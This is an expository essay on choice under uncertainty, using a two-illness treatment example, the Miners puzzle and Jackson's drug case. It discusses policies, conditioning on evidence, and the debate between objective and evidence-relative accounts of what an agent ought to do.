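# Choosing Without Knowing the True State: Evidence, Settled Outcomes and Policies

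## What does it mean to choose without knowing the true state?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person or a firm, should choose, given what it wants and believes. Most of the theory concerns choice under uncertainty, where the agent does not know some of the facts on which the result depends. A commuter boards a bus without knowing how heavy the traffic is. A doctor prescribes a drug without knowing for certain which disease the patient has. The traffic lies partly in the future, while the patient already has the disease. The same mathematics covers both cases, but most of the disputes are about cases where the unknown fact is already settled.

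### A patient with one of two illnesses

Suppose a patient has either illness A or illness B, and the doctor thinks the two equally likely. She can prescribe treatment A, treatment B or a mild drug that helps somewhat in either case.

| | Illness A | Illness B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment A | 100 | 0 |
| Treatment B | 0 | 100 |
| Mild drug | 70 | 70 |

The rows are the doctor's possible actions and the columns are the possible states. A state is a full description of the facts that, together with the action, determine the outcome. Each cell represents an outcome, and its number is the outcome's utility, a measure of how good it is. Richard Bradley recounts in *Decision Problems* (2017) that this layout comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage also required the states to be causally and probabilistically independent of the action. The illness meets both requirements. Prescribing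 treatment A does not cause illness A, and once the doctor has considered all her evidence, her choice of treatment A gives her no further evidence about which illness the patient has.

In reality, the outcome of a treatment depends on more than the illness, including the patient's age and whether the patient takes the pills. Savage wanted states that left out nothing relevant, and he called problems described in that much detail "grand-world" problems. The table above is a "small-world" problem, a coarse version of a grand-world one. Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* reports the philosopher James Joyce's view that an agent may rely on the coarse version to the extent that she has good reason to think the detailed one would give the same answer. We assume that it would in this example.

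If the doctor knew the state, she would only have to look down one column and take the largest number. She does not know it, so she needs probabilities. Her prior is the set of probabilities she has before observing anything, here 0.5 for each illness. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities across the states, with each utility weighted by the probability of its state:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

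Treatment A comes to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Treatment B also comes to 50, and the mild drug to 70. Expected utility theory, the standard account, recommends the action with the highest figure, so a doctor with nothing but her prior should prescribe the mild drug. (The mild drug is the best action in neither column. Whether that counts against prescribing it is a question about what "should" means.)

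More generally, if $p$ is the probability of illness A, treatment A is worth 100$p$ and is better than the mild drug exactly when $p$ is above 0.7. Treatment B is better than the mild drug when $p$ is below 0.3, and the mild drug is the best choice when $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7.

### A test that is right 80% of the time

The doctor can now run a test. Whichever illness the patient has, the test indicates the correct one 80% of the time and the other one 20% of the time. The result is an observation, which is evidence the agent receives.

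Among 100 patients like this one, 50 have illness A and 50 have illness B. In each group, 40 get the result that matches their illness and 10 get the other result. So 50 patients get result A, and 40 of them have illness A. A doctor who sees result A should therefore raise her probability for illness A from 0.5 to 40/50, or 0.8. This is her posterior, the probability she has after conditioning on the observation, which means keeping only the cases that fit what she saw and recomputing the proportions. By the posterior after result A, treatment A is worth 80, treatment B is worth 20 and the mild drug is still worth 70. Her probability for illness A is now above the 0.7 threshold. After result B, the same figures hold with A and B exchanged.

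A history is the sequence of the agent's observations and actions so far. If the doctor must run one test, her history when she prescribes has a single entry, either result A or result B. If she runs the test twice, there are four possible histories. If she can choose whether to run it, that choice is also part of the history.

### The nine policies

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history the agent might observe. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, counts the policies for someone who hears a weather forecast and then decides whether to take an umbrella. With three possible forecasts and two choices after each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies, including odd ones like taking the umbrella only when the forecast is sunny. The doctor can see two possible results and choose among three treatments after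 each, so she has 3 × 3 = 9 policies.

To evaluate a policy, the textbook goes through every complete way things could go if the agent followed it (a "possible world"), multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds up. For the doctor there are four such worlds under any policy. Under the policy of following the test, that is, giving treatment A on result A and treatment B on result B, they are these:

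| Illness | Result | Probability | Treatment given | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | 0.4 | A | 100 |
| A | B | 0.1 | B | 0 |
| B | A | 0.1 | A | 0 |
| B | B | 0.4 | B | 100 |

The expected utility is 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 80. The same sum for all nine policies gives:

| | Treatment A on result B | Treatment B on result B | Mild drug on result B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment A on result A | 50 | **80** | 75 |
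| Treatment B on result A | 20 | 50 | 45 |
| Mild drug on result A | 45 | 75 | 70 |

Three of these policies ignore the test: always treatment A (50), always treatment B (50) and always the mild drug (70). They score the same as those actions did before there was a test. Following the test only when it indicates one particular illness, and otherwise giving the mild drug, scores 75. Doing the opposite of what the test indicates scores 20, the lowest figure in the table.

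Nine is a small number of policies. With two compulsory runs of the test, the doctor would have 3⁴ = 81. If she could decide whether to order a single test, she would have 54, because there are two choices at the start and three treatments for each of the histories "no test", "result A" and "result B". That count includes policies such as "order no test; if there is a result A, give treatment B", whose second instruction is never used. A policy must by definition specify an action for every history, including those its own earlier steps rule out. Poole and Mackworth count the same way, and find 1,024 policies for an agent that can check for smoke after a report of people leaving a building and then decide whether to call for help.

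### Why "treat the true illness" is not on the list

Giving treatment A to patients with illness A and treatment B to patients with illness B would yield an expected utility of 100, more than any of the nine rules. But the doctor cannot follow this policy, because she observes only the result and never the illness.

Game theorists express this restriction with information sets, which are groups of situations that the agent cannot tell apart when she has to act. The doctor cannot distinguish a patient with illness A and result A from a patient with illness B and result A, so the two belong to one information set and she has to treat them the same way. "Treat the true illness" would require her to treat them differently. Game theorists call a policy a strategy, and *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) defines it as a complete contingent plan that assigns to each of the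 agent's information sets a choice available there. An agent's actions under any policy can therefore vary only with her evidence. A better test would give the doctor better policies, and a perfect one would make the 100 available.

The unavailable rule is still useful as a benchmark. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, define the regret of a policy in a given state as how far it falls short of the best feasible policy for an agent with "oracle knowledge" of that state. The best feasible policy is "always treatment A" if the illness is A and "always treatment B" if it is B. Each scores 100 for the illness it treats, but no available policy scores 100 for both. Following the test scores 80 whichever illness the patient has, so its regret is 20. Always giving the mild drug has a regret of 30. With a single prior, minimising expected regret and maximising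 expected utility select the same policy, because the benchmark does not depend on which policy the doctor picks.

### Before the test, after the test, after the diagnosis

The doctor can evaluate her options at three moments, and the figures differ each time.

Ex ante, before any observation arrives, she uses her prior to compare whole policies. The entries in the table of nine are calculated from this standpoint, and the best is 80.

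At the interim stage she has seen the result but still does not know the illness. If the result was A, what she would have done after result B no longer affects this patient. She uses her posterior to compare three treatments, which score 80, 20 and 70.

Ex post, the doctor knows the illness, perhaps because a laboratory has grown the culture. If it is illness B, treatment A was worth 0, the mild drug 70 and treatment B 100, with no need to weigh these values by probabilities. If she follows the test for 100 patients, she can expect to find afterwards that another prescription would have been worth the full 100 for about 20 of them.

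Economists have long known that the choice among these moments matters. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency that differ partly in when one evaluates people's welfare. Lim and Park distinguish the last two moments as this report does. Interim means that the data are in but the state is still unknown, and ex post means that no uncertainty remains.

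In the patient example, the ex ante and interim verdicts agree. The best policy assigns treatment A to result A, and treatment A is still the best act after result A is observed. Decision theorists call this agreement dynamic consistency. It holds here because an agent with a single prior who conditions on what she observes ordinarily carries out her best policy. But people sometimes depart from plans they judged best. Lim and Park mention a regulator that publishes a rule for approving new drugs and then, after seeing the trial data, rejects a drug that satisfies every condition of the rule.

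### Three things "the outcome cannot be changed" can mean

The patient was already ill when the doctor arrived. The claim that the matter is therefore settled, and that the doctor's choice cannot change it, can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

Choosing without knowing the true state can mean that the relevant fact is already settled. If the patient has illness A, no prescription will make it true that he had illness B instead. Almost everyone accepts that nobody can undo the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* separates this from the claim that nobody can affect the past, in the sense of now causing something to have happened then. Most people accept that too, though not quite as many. In the patient's case, the state is settled, but the outcome can still be 100, 0 or 70 because it also depends on the treatment. In other cases the outcome is settled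 too. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, describes a choice between two boxes that were filled yesterday with equal sums of money, so the agent will get the same amount whichever she takes. Gallow also warns against confusing control over what one believes with control over what is the case. Running the test moves the doctor's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 but doesn't change which illness the patient has.

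It can also mean that someone foreknows the result. Foreknowledge, in Gallow's sense, is knowledge about the future that the future events themselves have caused. A time traveller's report that the patient will make a full recovery would qualify, but a prognosis that the doctor works out from today's symptoms would not, however reliable it is. Gallow assumes that facts about the future are just as fixed as facts about the past, whether or not anyone knows them. Even so, the time traveller's report doesn't specify how the patient recovers, and the recovery may result from the treatment that the doctor is still considering.

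The third possibility is determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, determinism holds if, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix everything that happens afterwards. They would then fix the doctor's deliberation and prescription as well as the illness. The entry distinguishes determinism from fatalism and predictability, which people often confuse with it. Fatalism, in the entry's sense, holds that certain events will happen whatever anyone does, which deterministic laws do not imply. Predictability also differs from determinism, because a deterministic world can be too complicated for any agent inside it to forecast, and parts of a world that is not deterministic can be easy to forecast.

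These need not all hold in the patient's case. He can have illness A in a world with many chance events and no time traveller. The laws might also determine the doctor's prescription without anyone being in a position to know what it will be. Boris Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that the difference matters to how one should choose. In Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle of this kind, a reliable oracle has predicted the agent's choice, and the contents of a closed box already depend on the prediction. The agent knows that the contents are settled, but she need not believe that the past determined her choice. In a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, the agent is certain that the past and the laws determine what she will do, and she is betting on which act they determine.

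Several questions remain about agents in the doctor's position. Did she choose wrongly if she followed the test and the patient turned out to have the other illness? Why should her prescription depend on the result at all, and would her plans and her later choices still agree if she had no single prior to start from? It is also not obvious what a choice is for if the state, or the outcome itself, is already settled. The most contested cases involve a predictor, someone or something that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. In these cases, the policy that is best ex ante can require an act that looks plainly worse at the interim stage. According to updateless decision theories, the agent should perform that act anyway. Critics ask why she should when she already knows it will leave her worse off, and which prior was supposed to make the policy best.

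## Should a choice be judged by the facts or by what the agent knew?

In the patient example, the mild drug is the doctor's best choice before she runs the test, although one of the two treatments would certainly do more for the patient. Whether she ought to prescribe it depends on whether "ought" is relative to all the facts, including the illness she cannot observe, or only to her evidence. Philosophers usually discuss this question through two cases with higher stakes, in which almost everyone agrees on what the agent should do but not on why.

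### The best choice can be best in no state

Floodwater has trapped 100 miners. They are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a rescuer thinks the two equally likely. She can block one shaft or neither. If she blocks the shaft the miners are in, they all live. If she blocks the empty one, the miners' shaft floods completely and they all drown. If she blocks neither, both shafts partly flood and 10 miners die. Muñoz and Spencer use these figures in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* for a case that goes back to the philosophers Donald Regan and Derek Parfit.

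| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Block B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Block neither | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Blocking neither shaft has by far the highest expected value, but it is not the best act in either state. The rescuer knows that if she blocks neither, ten people will die who would have survived a different choice. She should block shaft A only if she is more than 90% confident that the miners are there.

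Frank Jackson's 1991 drug case has the same structure. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns a utility of 90 to partial relief, 100 to a complete cure and −100 to death. Drug A has an expected utility of 90, while B and C have 0 each. On these figures, B would have a higher expected utility than A only if Jill were more than 95% sure that B was the cure. A more realistic, lower utility for death would raise this threshold.

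Finding the best act in each state and then choosing among those acts can exclude the act with the highest expected value. In Miners, this procedure leaves only blocking shaft A and blocking shaft B, each of which saves 50 lives in expectation, and excludes blocking neither, which saves 90. It fails because it ignores how much better or worse each act is in each state. Blocking neither shaft saves 10 fewer lives than the best act wherever the miners are. Blocking shaft A saves 10 more lives than blocking neither if the miners are in A, but 90 fewer if they are in B.

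Choosing the act that is most likely to be best has the same defect, and it can go wrong even when the safe act is best in one of the states. *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance* (Sepielli 2012) compares an act with a 51% chance of a value of 100 and a 49% chance of −1,000,000 to an act with a certain value of 99. The gamble is more likely to be the best act, but its expected value is about −490,000. Sepielli's explanation is that value comes in degrees but being best does not. Someone who aims only at the best act treats a slightly worse act and a catastrophic one as equally bad failures.

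### When reasoning state by state works

An agent can still reason about each state separately. Leonard Savage, the statistician behind the table of states and actions, imagined a businessman who is considering buying a property and thinks the next presidential election matters to the purchase. The businessman finds that he would buy if the Democrat were going to win, and that he would also buy if the Republican were going to win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an agent ought to choose an act if she ought to choose it supposing that an event occurs and also ought to choose it supposing that the event does not occur, provided that she has no influence on whether it occurs.

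Expected utility theory implies the principle. If the probability of the event $E$ is the same whatever the agent does, the expected utility of any act $a$ is

$$EU(a) = P(E)\,EU(a \mid E) + (1-P(E))\,EU(a \mid \text{not } E)$$

An act with the higher figure in both terms must have the higher total, because the weights are the same for every act. The proviso about influence is needed because, if buying the property changed who won the election, the two acts would have different weights and the act with the lower figures could have the higher total.

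The principle does not apply in Miners, because it requires an act that the agent can perform in the same way whichever state obtains. The rescuer should block A on the supposition that the miners are in A, and block B on the supposition that they are in B, and these are different acts. Describing both as "blocking a shaft" does not make them a single act, since she would still have to block either A or B, and the choice that is right in one state is disastrous in the other.

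Some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, defend theories that allow an agent to give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble as a whole. These theories typically violate the sure-thing principle. People also violate it in practice. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. One group imagined that they had passed, another that they had failed, and a third that they would not learn the result for two days. Each student could buy the holiday, decline it, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open until after the result.

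| | Passed | Failed | Result unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| Do not buy | 16% | 12% | 7% |
| Pay $5 to decide later | 30% | 31% | 61% |

Most students who knew they had passed the exam bought the holiday, as did most who knew they had failed, but most of those who did not know their result paid to wait for it. Tversky and Shafir suggested that a student who has passed can take the holiday as a reward, and one who has failed can take it as a consolation. A student who does not yet know the result has neither reason clearly in mind.

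The shares alone don't show that any particular student chose unreasonably. A student who would buy only after passing has a good reason to wait, and the table doesn't show how many students were like that. Tversky and Shafir got better evidence about individuals by giving the same students three versions of a second problem at different times. Each version asked them to imagine that they had already played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and offered them another round. When they had won the first round, 69% accepted, and when they had lost it, 59% did. When they did not know the result, only 36% accepted. Most of those who accepted after both a win and a loss refused when the result was unknown.

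That second result has held up less well. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated both problems, comparing groups who each saw one version with people who saw all of them. They found the holiday effect again, and it was somewhat stronger, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.30, against 0.22 in the original. Their results for the gamble were not consistent with the original. So people seem willing to pay to learn a result before making some choices, but it is less clear that uncertainty makes them turn down a gamble they would take either way. Neither finding counts against the principle as advice. A student who would buy the holiday in both cases spends $5 on information that cannot change her choice.

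### Facts, evidence and beliefs

Miners also looks like a problem for logic. Pruss (2011), in *The Miner Puzzle*, lists five claims that all seem true:

1. One of the two shafts, A or B, holds the miners.
2. If shaft A holds them, the rescuers should block it.
3. If shaft B holds them, the rescuers should block it.
4. It is false that the rescuers should block A.
5. It is equally false that they should block B.

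Together these claims contradict each other if we accept modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "q" from "p" and "if p, then q". Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane, who made the puzzle prominent in 2010, concluded that modus ponens fails here. A less drastic response is that "should" has two meanings here. The conditionals are true if "should" depends on where the miners actually are, and the denials are true if it depends only on what the rescuers know.

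*“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter, 2011) distinguishes three views of what determines what an agent ought to do. According to objectivism, it depends on all the facts. On the evidence-relative view, it depends on the evidence available to the agent. On the belief-relative view, it depends on what she actually believes, whether or not her evidence supports it. Suppose a doctor's evidence strongly indicates that treatment A will cure a patient and treatment B will kill him, when in fact A will kill him and B will cure him. Objectivists such as G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson hold that she ought to give B. On the evidence-relative view, she ought to give A. The same is true on the belief-relative view if she believes what her evidence supports.

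One weakness of the belief-relative view is that it lets an agent escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth. It can also endorse bizarre behaviour. Fassio and Gao, in *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?*, repeat Daniel Greco's example of a man who is convinced that Martians are conspiring against him and buys large quantities of tin foil to make protective hats. His purchases may fit his beliefs perfectly, but in a natural sense they are still irrational. For this reason, the main dispute is between objectivism and the evidence-relative view.

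The case for the evidence-relative view begins with deliberation. Jill knows that prescribing drug A is not what she objectively ought to do, so she cannot reach the right prescription by doing what she believes she objectively ought to do. Kiesewetter argues that objectivism would even require her to rule drug A out. A rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do, and avoiding drug A is a necessary means to giving John the cure. If Jill were a consistent objectivist, she would therefore have to intend to avoid drug A, and so risk John's life to treat a skin complaint.

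Objectivists usually reply that Jill would be blameworthy for giving B or C, even though one of them is the right drug. Kiesewetter answers that this doesn't explain how she is supposed to decide. Peter Graham, an objectivist, does explain it, by holding that some wrongs are much graver than others and that a conscientious person will knowingly commit a minor wrong to avoid risking a terrible one. On this account Jill gives drug A. The account works because she weighs how bad each error would be against how likely it is, as in expected utility theory.

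Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, supports the evidence-relative view but rejects the argument that it always guides action and objectivism never does. A further difficulty for that argument is that, if the standard is what a reasonable person would do with the agent's evidence, an agent who is less than reasonable may be unable to work out what it requires. Mason also discusses Holly Smith's case of a doctor, Harry, who must choose between three treatments. He knows that the worst outcomes are the patient losing the use of a foot, the left hand and the right hand respectively, but he doesn't know the probabilities. A colleague who knows them tells him that the treatment that endangers the foot is not the best given those probabilities, but doesn't say which of the others is. Harry might still sensibly choose the treatment that endangers the foot. He would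 then be knowingly departing from what the better-informed standard recommends, just as Jill knowingly departs from the objective one.

Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, tries to rescue the argument with a weaker premise. He assumes only that someone can sometimes do what a theory recommends because she has correctly recognised that the theory recommends it. He argues that this would never be possible if objectivism were true. His argument relies on the assumption that anyone who is an objectivist about what to do must also be one about what to believe. Objectivists can reject this assumption if they think that the facts determine what we should do but our evidence determines what we should believe.

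Advice seems to favour objectivism. Suppose someone who knows that drug C is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to give C." That sounds true, and Jill might well reply that she was wrong to think she ought to give A. But her evidence supported A until the adviser spoke, so the remark looks false on the evidence-relative view.

Kiesewetter argues that what an agent ought to do depends on the evidence available to her when she has to act, not on the evidence available when somebody makes the judgment. The visitor speaks truly because Jill will have his information by the time she prescribes. If he is out of earshot, she ought to give A. If she hears him but has good reason to distrust him, she still ought to give A, because following his advice would be too dangerous. If her distrust is unreasonable, she ought to give C, because she has the evidence and is failing to use it. The hardest case is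 a bystander who knows that C is the cure, refuses to say so, and tells Jill that she ought to give A. Kiesewetter accepts that the bystander's statement would be true. He thinks it sounds wrong because people who give advice normally imply that they have used the best information they can share.

Advice does not clearly support objectivism. Richard Chappell points out in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) that people often advise each other based on incomplete information. A visitor who was only 99% sure that C was the cure could also say "You ought to give C", meaning that C had the best expected value given his better evidence. If a visitor knew no more than Jill does, the right advice would be to give A.

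The same issue arises in hindsight. Mason imagines Jill later discovering that blood type determines which drug is the cure, and saying that the right thing would have been to prescribe B. John can say that she did the right thing in giving him the safe drug and that B would have been wrong. Both remarks are natural, because Jill wants to learn something for her next patient and John is judging whether he has a sensible doctor. So the doctor who follows the 80% test and treats the wrong illness has made no error of judgment, although she can truly say afterwards that the other treatment would have been better.

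People find it hard to keep these judgments apart. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five studies of this problem, which they called "outcome bias". Students read about medical decisions and monetary gambles, including how they had turned out, and rated the quality of the thinking behind them. In one case a physician decided to go ahead with a heart operation, knowing that 8% of patients die from it. The students had all the relevant information that the physician had, but they rated the decision more highly in the version where the patient survived than in the one where he died. Students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes affected them anyway. Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first of these studies in 2023 with several hundred participants and again found the bias. A reader can learn almost nothing from one patient's death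 about whether the physician was right to accept an 8% risk.

Many philosophers conclude that "ought" has several senses. Suppose a pill will kill James, but he reasonably believes it will cure him. Sepielli thinks one person can truly say that James ought not to take it and another that he ought to, without contradicting each other. Fox and Kiesewetter object that this doesn't help the person who has to decide. Jill may know that she ought to prescribe A in one sense and ought not to in another, but she can't do both, and she still needs to know what to do. Telling her that "what to do" also has two senses would only raise the question again.

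Fox and Kiesewetter are right that deliberation needs a single answer, but it doesn't follow that the other senses of "should" are mistaken. Chappell suggests that a conscientious person ultimately cares about something objective, such as how many people live, and decides by asking which act offers the best prospect of it. That fits Miners well, since the number of survivors depends on the facts, and the rescuer's evidence determines which act is the best way to try to save people. When decision theorists say what an agent should choose, they normally use "should" in this evidence-relative sense.

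### Knowing that one ought to block a shaft

It would be natural to keep one link between the two oughts. Jill doesn't know which drug she objectively ought to prescribe, and that seems to be why the objective ought is no use to her. If she did know, surely she should act on it. Muñoz and Spencer argue that even this modest claim is false, using a puzzle they call New Miners:

1. Either the rescuer objectively ought to block shaft A, or she objectively ought to block shaft B.
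2. If an agent objectively ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, then she objectively ought to do the other thing too. Someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France.
3. Blocking shaft A entails blocking a shaft, and so does blocking shaft B. So wherever the miners are, the rescuer objectively ought to block a shaft.
4. She can follow this reasoning, so she knows that she objectively ought to block a shaft.
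5. If an agent knows that she objectively ought to do something, then she ought to do it relative to her evidence.
6. So, relative to her evidence, the rescuer ought to block a shaft.

The conclusion is plainly false, since blocking a shaft carries an even chance of losing all 100 lives. In the original puzzle, the rescuer's problem was that she did not know which shaft she objectively ought to block. Here she knows for certain that she objectively ought to block one of the shafts, and she still shouldn't do it. Muñoz and Spencer reject the fifth claim, which says that if she knows she objectively ought to do something, then she ought to do it given her evidence.

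The alternative is to reject the second claim, which philosophers call upward monotonicity. It has well-known apparent counterexamples. If you ought to post a letter, it sounds odd to conclude that you ought to post it or burn it. Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review, but if he accepted, he would never write it, so arguably he ought not to accept. Muñoz and Spencer defend monotonicity by pointing to how related words behave. "You don't have to wear a tie or scarf" entails "You don't have to wear a tie", which is what we should expect if "have to" is monotonic. They add that, even if monotonicity fails in other cases, someone who knew where the miners were would advise the rescuer to block the right shaft, and in doing so would obviously advise blocking a shaft.

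Chappell replied that this is the wrong test. If the rescuer could ask an all-knowing adviser only "Should I block a shaft?", and would block the empty one if told yes, a benevolent adviser would say no. On Chappell's view, whether she objectively ought to block a shaft depends on which shaft she would block, so monotonicity fails and the puzzle does not arise. If she blocked the wrong shaft and drowned everyone, it would be strange to say that she had at least done one thing she ought to have done.

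Muñoz and Spencer agree that a bare "yes" would be bad advice. They conclude that some true claims about what one objectively ought to do are unsuitable as advice, whereas Chappell concludes that the claim was not true. Spencer also accepted a legitimate notion that depends on what would actually happen, but doubted that "ought" ever expresses it. Chappell himself suspected that much of the dispute was about terminology, and the dispute gives the rescuer no reason to block a shaft.

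Partial knowledge of the objective ought does seem to help in some cases. An avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in cave C or cave D, and a team leader thinks the two equally likely. No one freezes if the team goes to the right cave first, but 50 climbers die if it goes to the wrong one first. Ten more will die on the descent unless the team has snowmobiles. The leader does not know which cave to choose, but she knows that she should send the snowmobiles, which raise the expected number of survivors from 65 to 75. Muñoz and Spencer propose that the difference lies in the values. Snowmobiles save ten more lives whichever cave the team visits first, while blocking a shaft may save everyone or no one.

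They then find an exception to their own proposal. Suppose the leader's record reliably shows that she chooses the empty cave 90% of the time when she sends snowmobiles and 50% of the time when she doesn't, because she unconsciously wishes to see them in majestic empty caverns. Sending them gives an expected 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 survivors, against 65 without them. Snowmobiles are better whichever cave she chooses, but sending them makes her more likely to choose the worse cave. Reasoning case by case fails here for the same reason it would fail for a businessman whose purchase could swing the election.

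Evidence is still linked to objective value, but the objective ought has no independent authority. Chappell reaches a similar position with a different argument. If a conscientious person's ultimate aim were to avoid acting wrongly, she could achieve it by making herself so incompetent that she had almost no moral obligations. No decent person would want that, so she must ultimately care about how good her options are, not whether she acts rightly.

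### When an agent does not know her own evidence

The evidence-relative view is attractive partly because an agent seems to have better access to her evidence than to the facts. Isaacs and Levinstein challenge that assumption in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*. They call a condition luminous if an agent can know that it holds whenever it does. Following Timothy Williamson, they argue that an agent's credences (degrees of belief), utilities and even available acts are not luminous. For example, nobody can tell by introspection whether her credence in rain is 0.523924357 or 0.523924358. So even an agent who understands expected utility theory perfectly may be unsure which act maximizes her expected utility.

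The standard theory can tell an agent to accept a bet that she cannot win. Jane has a credence of 1/2 that it will rain, but she thinks it only 50% likely that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is not 1/2 and costs her $1 if it is. The expected value appears to be 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1, or 50 cents, so the standard theory tells her to accept. But her credence is 1/2, and anyone with her credences would lose. An ordinary bet on rain at the same odds is different, because someone with the same credences could win it.

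Isaacs and Levinstein propose that a rational agent should never choose an act that is guaranteed, given her actual credences, utilities and options, to turn out worse than an alternative. They therefore calculate expected utility conditional on the agent's actual situation, including facts about her own mind of which she is unsure. On this calculation, Jane's bet is worth −$1, so she should refuse it. They call such theories "self-confident". But Jane may have no way of telling that she should refuse. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard theories are sometimes just as hard to follow, because they too depend on credences that the agent may misjudge.

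Their argument undermines the claim that an agent can always work out what she ought to do relative to her evidence, but it does not help the objectivist about Miners. The miners' location does not follow from the rescuer's state of mind, so on a self-confident theory each shaft still has a probability of one half and she ought to block neither. Blocking neither is best for any probability between 0.1 and 0.9 that the miners are in a given shaft, so she can be quite badly wrong about her own credence and still choose correctly.

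Another proposal, knowledge-based decision theory, replaces credences with knowledge. An agent still maximises expected value, but the probabilities come from conditioning a suitable prior on everything she knows. This fits the way people criticise each other's choices. Because Jack doesn't know that his lottery ticket will lose, it seems irrational for him to give it up for a pittance. The proposal also excludes the Martian conspiracy, since nobody knows that it exists. It makes no difference in Miners, where the rescuer knows that the miners are in one of the shafts but not which one.

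One consequence is that everything the agent knows gets a probability of 1. If Jill can know from a reliable textbook that drug A is safe, then the remaining chance of a misprint should not affect her choice, however terrible the result would be. Anyone who thinks she should check the label when a life depends on it must either deny that she knows the drug is safe or give some other reason for checking.

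Fassio and Gao raise a different objection. Grace is searching for her keys and remembers only that she left them somewhere in the dining room. She looks straight at them on an otherwise empty table, fails to register them, and goes on searching elsewhere. Because she has formed no new belief, she has gained no knowledge of where they are. Given what she knows, the keys are no more likely to be on the table than on the sofa or the windowsill, so under the theory, her continued search is rational. Fassio and Gao find this as hard to accept as the tin-foil hats, though they acknowledge that other philosophers disagree about such cases. On Kiesewetter's version of the evidence-relative view, by contrast, Grace ought to pick up the keys, because her available evidence includes whatever she would take into account if she were using her rational capacities properly, and she is looking straight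 at them.

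## Why should an action depend on the history the agent has observed?

If what an agent ought to do depends on her evidence, a doctor may have to give one treatment after result A and another after result B. It is less obvious that she should revise her probabilities by conditioning on the result. John Wentworth's *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning* derives this rule from the search for the best policy, without assuming that the agent sets out to update her beliefs.

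### Filling in the policy one row at a time

The doctor's policy is a lookup table with one row for each test result, and she has to write a treatment in each row. If $\pi(o)$ is the treatment that policy $\pi$ assigns to result $o$, the policy's expected utility is

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_o \sum_s P(s,o)\,u(\pi(o),s)$$

where $P(s,o)$ is the prior probability that the patient has illness $s$ and the test gives result $o$.

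Suppose she is filling in the row for result A. Her entry makes no difference in the worlds where the test gives result B, because there she will read the other row. She can therefore ignore those worlds. In the two that remain, the patient has either illness A, with a weight of 0.4, or illness B, with a weight of 0.1.

| Entry for result A | From illness A (weight 0.4) | From illness B (weight 0.1) | Sum | Sum ÷ 0.5 |
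| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment A | 40 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Mild drug | 28 | 7 | 35 | 70 |
| Treatment B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The two weights add up to 0.5, which is the probability of getting result A at all. Dividing by it turns 0.4 and 0.1 into 0.8 and 0.2, the doctor's posterior, and turns the sums into the interim figures of 80, 70 and 20. The ranking stays the same, because the division scales every sum by the same positive factor. So the best entry in any row is the act with the highest expected utility by the posterior:

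$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,u(a,s)$$

The method also saves work. The doctor can find the best of her nine policies by comparing the three treatments twice, once for each test result. If she must run the test twice, she has 81 policies but only needs to compare the treatments four times, once for each possible pair of results.

The argument also applies to a group whose members have observed different things, not only to a single mind that changes over time. In a companion post, *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth imagines friends looking for a copy of a film to watch in the evening. One finds that Netflix doesn't have it. Another searches a pile of DVDs without success and then checks Netflix too, because he hasn't heard. No friend knows everything the group knows, but each still does best by conditioning on what he or she has found, together with a prior about what the others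 know and will do.

### What the derivation assumes

The crucial step, dropping the worlds with result B, is legitimate only if the entry for result A has no effect in those worlds. Wentworth notes that this condition fails in problems like Newcomb's, where a predictor may act on a forecast of the entry. The argument also assumes that the agent's actions do not affect what she later observes, but this assumption is easier to relax. If the doctor can choose whether to order the test, she labels the rows with histories, which include her own earlier actions, and conditions on those histories.

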